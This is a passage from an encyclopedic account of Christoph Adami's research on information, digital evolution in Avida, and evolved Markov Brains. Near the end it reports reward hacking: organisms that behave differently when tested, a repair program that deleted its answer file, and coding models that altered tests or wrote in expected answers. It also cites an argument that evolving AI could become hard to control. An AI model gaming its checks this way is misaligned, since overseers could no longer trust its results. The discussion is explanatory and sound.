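For example, a stretch of DNA might have three sites. If every member of the population has A at the first site, that site has an entropy of 0 and contributes 2 bits to the complexity. If half have A and half have G at the second, its entropy is 1 and it contributes 1 bit. If all four letters are equally common at the third, its entropy is 2 and it contributes nothing. The complexity is then $2 + 1 + 0 = 3$ bits.

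For the test in Avida, the researchers kept 3,600 organisms at a fixed length of 100 instructions, drawn from an alphabet of 28. The ancestor was mostly filler, and the copying error rate was 1 per cent per instruction. As the population adapted, more sites became fixed. Complexity rose over the run, with temporary overshoots each time a helpful mutation took over. Nearly every organism then descended from one recent ancestor, so even useless sites looked conserved until new mutations made them vary again.

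The team examined one such takeover by comparing organisms from generations 2,991 and 3,194. They made mutants of each with up to eight changes, counted how many worked at least as well as the original, and extrapolated to the whole genome. They estimated complexity at 49.4 instructions before the takeover and 55.0 after it, a gain of about six. The increase itself is more certain than its size, which fell to 3.0 when the researchers counted only mutants exactly as fit as the original, excluding fitter ones.

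Adami and his co-authors argued that selection must increase complexity. Biologists disagreed about whether evolution has any such tendency. Stephen Jay Gould, for example, held that apparent progress is a random walk that began near the minimum possible complexity, so life had little room to become simpler. Adami and his co-authors compared selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that creates order in a gas by observing the molecules and letting only some of them through a door. A mutation is like a random measurement of the environment, and selection keeps the informative ones. In a large population that has reached equilibrium in a fixed environment, the sites in the genome that are free to vary are already as random as they can be. A harmful mutation dies out, while a helpful one constrains sites that used to vary freely, so entropy falls and complexity rises.

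This explains a trend well, but the paper's "must always increase" is too strong. A mutation could replace a long, clumsy piece of code with a short one that works better, raising fitness while leaving fewer sites that need protecting. The paper's reply is that a population in which damaged information could raise fitness was never at equilibrium, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

They also listed conditions under which the demon fails. When the environment changes, genes that described the old one lose their meaning and decay. Sexual reproduction can let harmful mutations accumulate, and in a small population every organism may pick up a harmful mutation at the same time. A high mutation rate, which they did not list, can also make the demon fail, because selection can protect information only if it removes errors faster than copying adds them. Selection could not do this at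 the highest mutation rates in Adami and Brown's addition experiments.

The formula gives the wrong complexity when sites depend on each other. Suppose that half of a population has A at two sites and the other half has T at both. Each site has an entropy of 1 bit, so the formula gives a complexity of $4 - 2 = 2$ bits. But each site determines the other, so their joint entropy is only 1 bit and the true complexity is $4 - 1 = 3$ bits. The formula leaves out the bit that the sites share. Using the joint entropy of whole genomes would solve this in theory, but there are so many possible genomes that no real population is large enough to estimate it. This is why the team turned to mutants in Avida.

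*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that physical complexity, as Adami and Cerf originally defined it, may include features of the environment that have no effect on fitness. Their definition started from algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that can produce a given sequence. They then moved to entropy by asserting that the average algorithmic complexity of a collection of sequences is about equal to its entropy. The objection damages the original definition more than the working formula, because a site normally stays the same for long only if changing it reduces fitness.

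### Two books

Adami's textbook *Introduction to Artificial Life* (1998) grew out of his lectures at Caltech. In it, he defines life as a property of a group of units that share information in a physical form and keep their entropy well below the maximum for far longer than the material alone would last. A DNA molecule decays, for instance, but its sequence survives as long as organisms keep copying it. Adami then develops a physics of evolving populations, with chapters on information, heat, complexity and avalanches, and tests much of it in Avida. In the last chapter, he argues that populations adapt best when the mutation rate is close to the level at which they would start to lose their information.

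Reviewers admired the book but objected to its title. In the 1999 review *Introduction to Artificial Life*, Hales called it a "contribution" instead of an introduction. He found it rigorous and clear but too hard for many readers without a physics background, and did not see the purpose of the chapter on percolation. Taylor's deeper criticism, in *Book Review*, was that much of the theory assumes a single species, or species that hardly affect one another. Taylor suspected that organisation and ecology set living things apart, and pointed out that the most lifelike results from Tierra were its parasites. Rainey later made much the same complaint about Avida.

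In *The Evolution of Biological Information*, Adami (2024) extends the argument to all of biology. The biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky said that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. In *Christoph Adami on How Information Makes Sense of Biology*, a February 2024 episode of the Mindscape podcast, Adami proposes replacing "evolution" with "information". The book returns to Maxwell's demon and follows the gain and loss of information in HIV. It treats the origin of life as the problem of how the minimum information needed for self-copying came together before there was any selection to accumulate it. Later chapters cover cooperation, which depends on communication, and intelligence, which uses information to predict the future. In a summary published by Zeringue (2024), Adami describes cancer as basically the result of a "failure to communicate".

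Wilson (2024), in *The evolution of biological information*, found the case persuasive and recommended the book for advanced biology courses, but warned about the mathematics. He was writing as an information scientist, so his praise is better evidence that Adami argues clearly than that biologists will adopt the approach. Sergey Kryazhimskiy reviewed the book for *The Quarterly Review of Biology*. In a line that Langdon quotes in a bibliography, he singles out the idea that life extracts information from its environment through natural selection. The 2000 paper made the same argument, which the book applies to everything from viruses to brains. Adami's slogan is best read as a proposal about what biologists should measure, since by his own account evolution supplies the information.

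## Evolving artificial brains instead of designing them

Adami wanted to work on artificial intelligence before he became a physicist. In December 1985, as a student at Bonn, he wrote an essay for his applications to computer science graduate programmes. Adami (2017) recalls in *The mind as a computational system* that none of the schools invited him, "so I became a theoretical physicist instead". He released part of the essay unchanged in memory of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose work it discusses.

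The essay follows the approach that dominated AI at the time, which stored knowledge as logical statements and derived new ones by rule. Given that all elephants are grey and that Clyde is an elephant, a program can add to its database that Clyde is grey. Fodor had objected that this does not explain how such statements relate to the world. Adami replied, following Wittgenstein, that words in isolation don't mean anything either, and that words and statements both get their meaning from their links to others. A program that also kept records about its own database could arrive at the statement that it has the impression of having a mind. Adami thought this impression was all people could be sure of in their own case, so he saw no barrier in principle to a machine with a mind, though he did not suggest evolving one.

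### The case for evolution

By 2015 Adami had lost faith in designing minds. *Robots with instincts*, his commentary in *Nature* (Adami, 2015), discussed a six-legged robot that could find a new way to walk after being damaged. Antoine Cully and colleagues had first let it try many thousands of movements and record how well each one worked. Once damaged, it used this record to choose which movements to try. Its 36 control parameters allowed far too many combinations to search blindly, but its body ruled out most of them.

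Adami admired the result but doubted that the method would extend to planning in an uncertain world, because the researchers had designed the algorithm by hand. Nobody had managed to design a robot with the quick intuition of even a small rodent. He wrote that it was perhaps "time to give up on the idea that we can design brains". People know how to use evolution, he argued, so they should "let evolution create for us what we do not understand".

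This argument also requires that evolution in a computer can produce a brain in a reasonable time. In nature, this took hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals. A computer can run generations much faster, but it has to simulate both the animals and a world complex enough for intelligence to be an advantage.

From 2021 to 2024 Adami made the case at greater length in a series of columns for the journal *Artificial Life*. His stated goal was to evolve artificial brains, put them into mobile robots and arrive at sentient machines. After columns on the history of AI and on building neural networks, he turned in 2023 to the question of what intelligence is. He treats it as a trait that reduces an organism's uncertainty about its world and so helps it leave more offspring. Its elements include memory, learning, prediction and sorting things into categories. On this view even a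 bacterium that swims towards sugar has a little intelligence, as he had already argued in *Nature*. He had also answered the worry about meaning in a different way, by arguing that a brain state is about something in the world to the extent that the two share information, which an experimenter can measure.

Adami's main collaborator in this work is Arend Hintze. By 2012 Hintze was in Adami's department at Michigan State, and by 2017 he had posts there in computer science and integrative biology. By 2022 he had moved to Dalarna University in Falun, Sweden, but was still affiliated with BEACON in 2024.

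### How a Markov Brain works

Most of their evolved brains are Markov Brains, networks of small logic gates that read and write a shared row of binary states. Jeffrey Edlund at Caltech wrote the first version, and the first paper to use it appeared in 2011. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) traces the name to hidden Markov models, a statistical method for recognising patterns in molecular sequences.

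Each state, or node, is 0 or 1. Some nodes are sensors, some control the motors, and the rest are hidden and can serve as memory. At each step the world sets the sensors. All the gates then read their input nodes at once and write their outputs into the next set of states. A node that several gates write to becomes 1 if any of them writes a 1. The motor nodes determine how the agent moves, and the cycle repeats. Later versions also allow other types of gate and states between 0 and 1.

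Hintze and colleagues give the example of a gate with two inputs and two outputs. The first output is AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The second is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is. Suppose that the gate reads a sensor and a memory node, and writes AND to a motor and XOR back to the memory node:

| Sensor now | Memory now | Motor next | Memory next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
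| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the memory starts at 0, the first signal sets it to 1 and the motor stays off. The memory stays at 1 until the next signal, which turns the motor on and resets the memory to 0. This single gate makes the agent act on every second signal, however far apart the signals are. A gate can also be probabilistic, with each row of its table giving the probabilities of the four possible outputs.

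The genome is a list of up to 20,000 numbers, each from 0 to 255 in the older versions. The number 42 followed by 213 marks the start of a gene for a probabilistic gate. (The 42 is a tribute to Douglas Adams.) The numbers after this marker specify how many inputs and outputs the gate has, which nodes they connect to, and what its table contains. Anything outside a gene has no effect on the brain until a mutation creates a new start marker there.

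Evolution typically begins with 100 random genomes. The software builds a brain from each, lets it control an agent and scores the agent's behaviour. Genomes with higher scores get more copies in the next generation, and the copies mutate. Some mutations change one number. Others delete a stretch of 256 to 512 numbers or copy such a stretch to another part of the genome. Copying can duplicate a whole gate and leave the spare free to change. In the example, a mutation that turned the 1 in the second row into a 0 would make the memory last for only one step, and the agent would respond only to two signals in a row. A population usually needs thousands of generations to settle on a solution.

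### Catching blocks

In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012), Marstaller, Hintze and Adami asked whether evolved brains form internal models of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that robots could do without such models. Marstaller and colleagues thought his approach had stalled for lack of them, and that evolution would produce the models engineers had struggled to build.

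The agent moves left and right along the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right sides connect. Blocks fall diagonally, one at a time, and reach the bottom after 20 steps. The agent must catch blocks two cells wide and avoid those four cells wide. It has four upward-looking sensors with a two-cell blind spot in the middle, so most of its sensor readings could come from either size of block. It can succeed only by comparing readings from different moments. In every generation, each brain faced all 80 combinations of 20 starting positions, two block sizes and two directions. Each correct response multiplied its score by 1.1 and each mistake divided it by 1.1, so getting one more case right raised the score by 21 per cent.

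The researchers evolved Markov Brains and ordinary neural networks, each with 16 nodes, in 200 runs of 10,000 generations. In 18 of the 200 runs, the Markov Brains evolved to handle all 80 cases. The best neural network handled 77.

To measure internal models, the team defined representation as the information that a brain's internal states $M$ share with the environment $E$, beyond what the sensors $S$ show at that moment:

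$$R = I(E;M|S).$$

A digital camera has an $R$ of zero because its sensors completely determine its internal state. If the agent's sensors are blank and the block is equally likely to be moving left or right, a brain that remembers the direction has one bit of representation. As the Markov Brains evolved, $R$ rose along with fitness, and their movements came to depend less on the latest sensor readings and more on hidden nodes. At the end of the runs, Markov Brains with higher $R$ also tended to be fitter (a correlation of 0.55), but the neural networks showed no such link.

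This is good evidence that selection can produce internal models when a task requires memory. Both kinds of network evolved, so the comparison doesn't show whether evolution is better than other ways of making a brain. It also doesn't settle which kind evolves better, because mutations affect the two very differently and the neural networks were still improving when the runs ended.

Only 9 per cent of the Markov Brain runs reached a perfect score, and evolution often gets stuck in this way. In *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015) report that genetic algorithms, the programs that run this kind of search, sometimes miss the best solutions. They found that populations could do better if selection also favoured brains that scored well on measures of how they handle information.

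### Evolution against backpropagation

Engineers usually train a neural network by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output error and adjusts each weight according to its share in that error. In *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, Hintze and Adami (2022) compared this method with neuroevolution, which uses mutation and selection to find a network's weights or wiring.

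They gave both methods the same network, with four inputs, 16 nodes that feed back into one another, and eight outputs. It had to identify a block as large or small, bright or dark, and on the left or right. The block appeared early, midway or late, for two of four time steps, which made 24 cases in all. Each method produced 50 networks, and all 100 performed perfectly, so any remaining difference would lie in how the networks worked.

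When the researchers added random noise to the weights, the evolved networks lost less performance than the others. They also had more weights at or near zero. Hintze and Adami tracked the flow of information by measuring how well the current state of a group of nodes predicted another node's next state, beyond what that node's own current state predicted. Information per node was highest for groups of three in the evolved networks and for groups of two in the others. Larger groups can store information redundantly, which might explain the evolved networks' greater resistance to noise.

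Hintze and Adami conclude that backpropagation improves a network's function without regard to its structure, whereas evolution improves both. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence. With either method, the amount of information passing through a set of connections did not correlate with how much the network depended on them. They tested only one small task and one simple version of each method, and they name different optimisers for backpropagation in two parts of the paper. The finding about noise is the most useful, but it still needs to be tested on networks of practical size.

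### Artificial agents among people

In a later study, *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024), the simulated people evolve and the AI agents follow fixed rules. The study simulates groups of five. Each member can put $1 into a pot, which the game multiplies by $r$ and divides equally among all five. Contributors get back only $r/5$ of their own dollar, so they lose money on it unless $r$ is at least 5, even though everyone would gain if all five contributed at any $r$ above 1.

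The researchers replaced some group members with AI agents. Forcing the agents to contribute did not make the simulated people more generous. Letting people control the agents was no better, because they evolved to have the agents contribute while keeping their own money. Only agents that copied the person's own behaviour helped. If a fraction $\rho$ of the four other members are copying agents, a person's dollar brings in $4\rho$ more, and contributing pays when

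$$r \ge \frac{5}{1+4\rho}.$$

Replacing half of the others lowers the threshold from 5 to about 1.7. The model represents these agents only as probabilities of contributing, not as language models, and assumes that they can copy a choice in a game played only once. Hintze and Adami suggest that governments could set such rules for AI, for example for how self-driving cars treat other drivers.

### Small brains and large models

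The most serious evidence against Adami's 2015 proposal is that the strongest AI systems of late 2026 are large neural networks that developers train with backpropagation. The networks in Hintze and Adami's comparison had about 450 connections, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

The gap arises because one round of backpropagation in a network with a million weights indicates which way to move each weight, whereas a trial of a mutated network yields a single score, which doesn't show which mutations helped. Even in the small comparison of 2022, evolution needed more than 2,000 generations of 100 networks, or over 200,000 trials, while backpropagation needed 5,000 passes through the data. *Playing Atari with few neurons*, a study of programs that play video games, notes that neuroevolution matches the best methods where a small network is enough but generally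 does worse with deep networks.

Some evolved networks have been large. Foresight Institute's *Can "artificial life" evolve intelligence?* quotes a *New Scientist* report that a method called HyperNEAT had evolved brains with "millions of connections". HyperNEAT evolves a small network that generates the wiring of a large one, so evolution has far fewer numbers to search. That makes size less of an obstacle, but nobody has used the method to produce anything like a modern language model.

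Adami was still partly right, because nobody designs the inner workings of a language model by hand. Engineers choose an architecture, a goal and the training data, and an automatic process finds weights that they only partly understand. In his 1985 essay, Adami had backed the approach that lost. In 2015 he correctly expected hand design to fail, but he chose the wrong replacement.

His best reply is that evolution can prepare a network to learn by gradient descent, much as animals inherit a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) imitates this by running a genetic algorithm and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that backpropagation makes possible) in separate steps. Earlier hybrids passed learned weights directly to offspring, whereas animals mostly don't inherit what their parents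 learned. As the title indicates, evolution sped up the learning that followed.

Evolutionary search is also used with language models. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a computer program, another program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of a method from 1969. The approach is close to the evolved software that Adami once proposed to Microsoft, except that the mutations come from a language model instead of being random, which makes them much more likely to produce working code.

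These systems support Adami's belief in the power of selection, but they do not evolve brains, and they depend on a network trained by gradient descent to supply good mutations. They also work only where a program can score the answers reliably. So far, there is little evidence for his larger claim that evolution is the way to general intelligence.

### Selection and the stated score

Another problem with any method that improves a score is that the score may not capture what its author wanted. Adami co-wrote *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of anecdotes led by Joel Lehman, with more than 50 authors. Researchers who study language models also cite it, for example in *From Text to Life* (2024).

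In one of the stories, Charles Ofria used Avida to see how a population would evolve without mutations that made organisms reproduce faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, the software tested it in isolation and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction still sped up, because the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received inputs that occurred only in the test. Ofria then made the test's inputs match those of the main world. Organisms soon evolved that performed the speed-raising computations only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test.

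In another story, a system used evolution to repair software. It tested the program by comparing its output with a file of correct answers, and one evolved solution deleted the file.

AI researchers call this reward hacking when a model in training earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Language models that write code have altered the tests they were supposed to pass, or written in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Developers train these models with gradients rather than evolution, but both methods favour whatever raises the score, and a test can itself become something to adapt to, as it did for Ofria's organisms. Researchers can remove the gates of a small Markov Brain one at a time to learn what each one does, but that advantage would shrink as evolved brains grew.

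Evolution might create another danger if AI systems could reproduce. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that evolution tends to produce selfish actors whose interests depart from human goals. Müller told the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that AI systems that evolve would be "particularly hard to control". According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the three also think the debate about AI risk focuses too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence.

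Adami asked in his columns what risks come with building a sentient machine and whether trying to build one is ethical at all. He has no known interview or essay from 2025 or 2026 that takes a position on AI risk.
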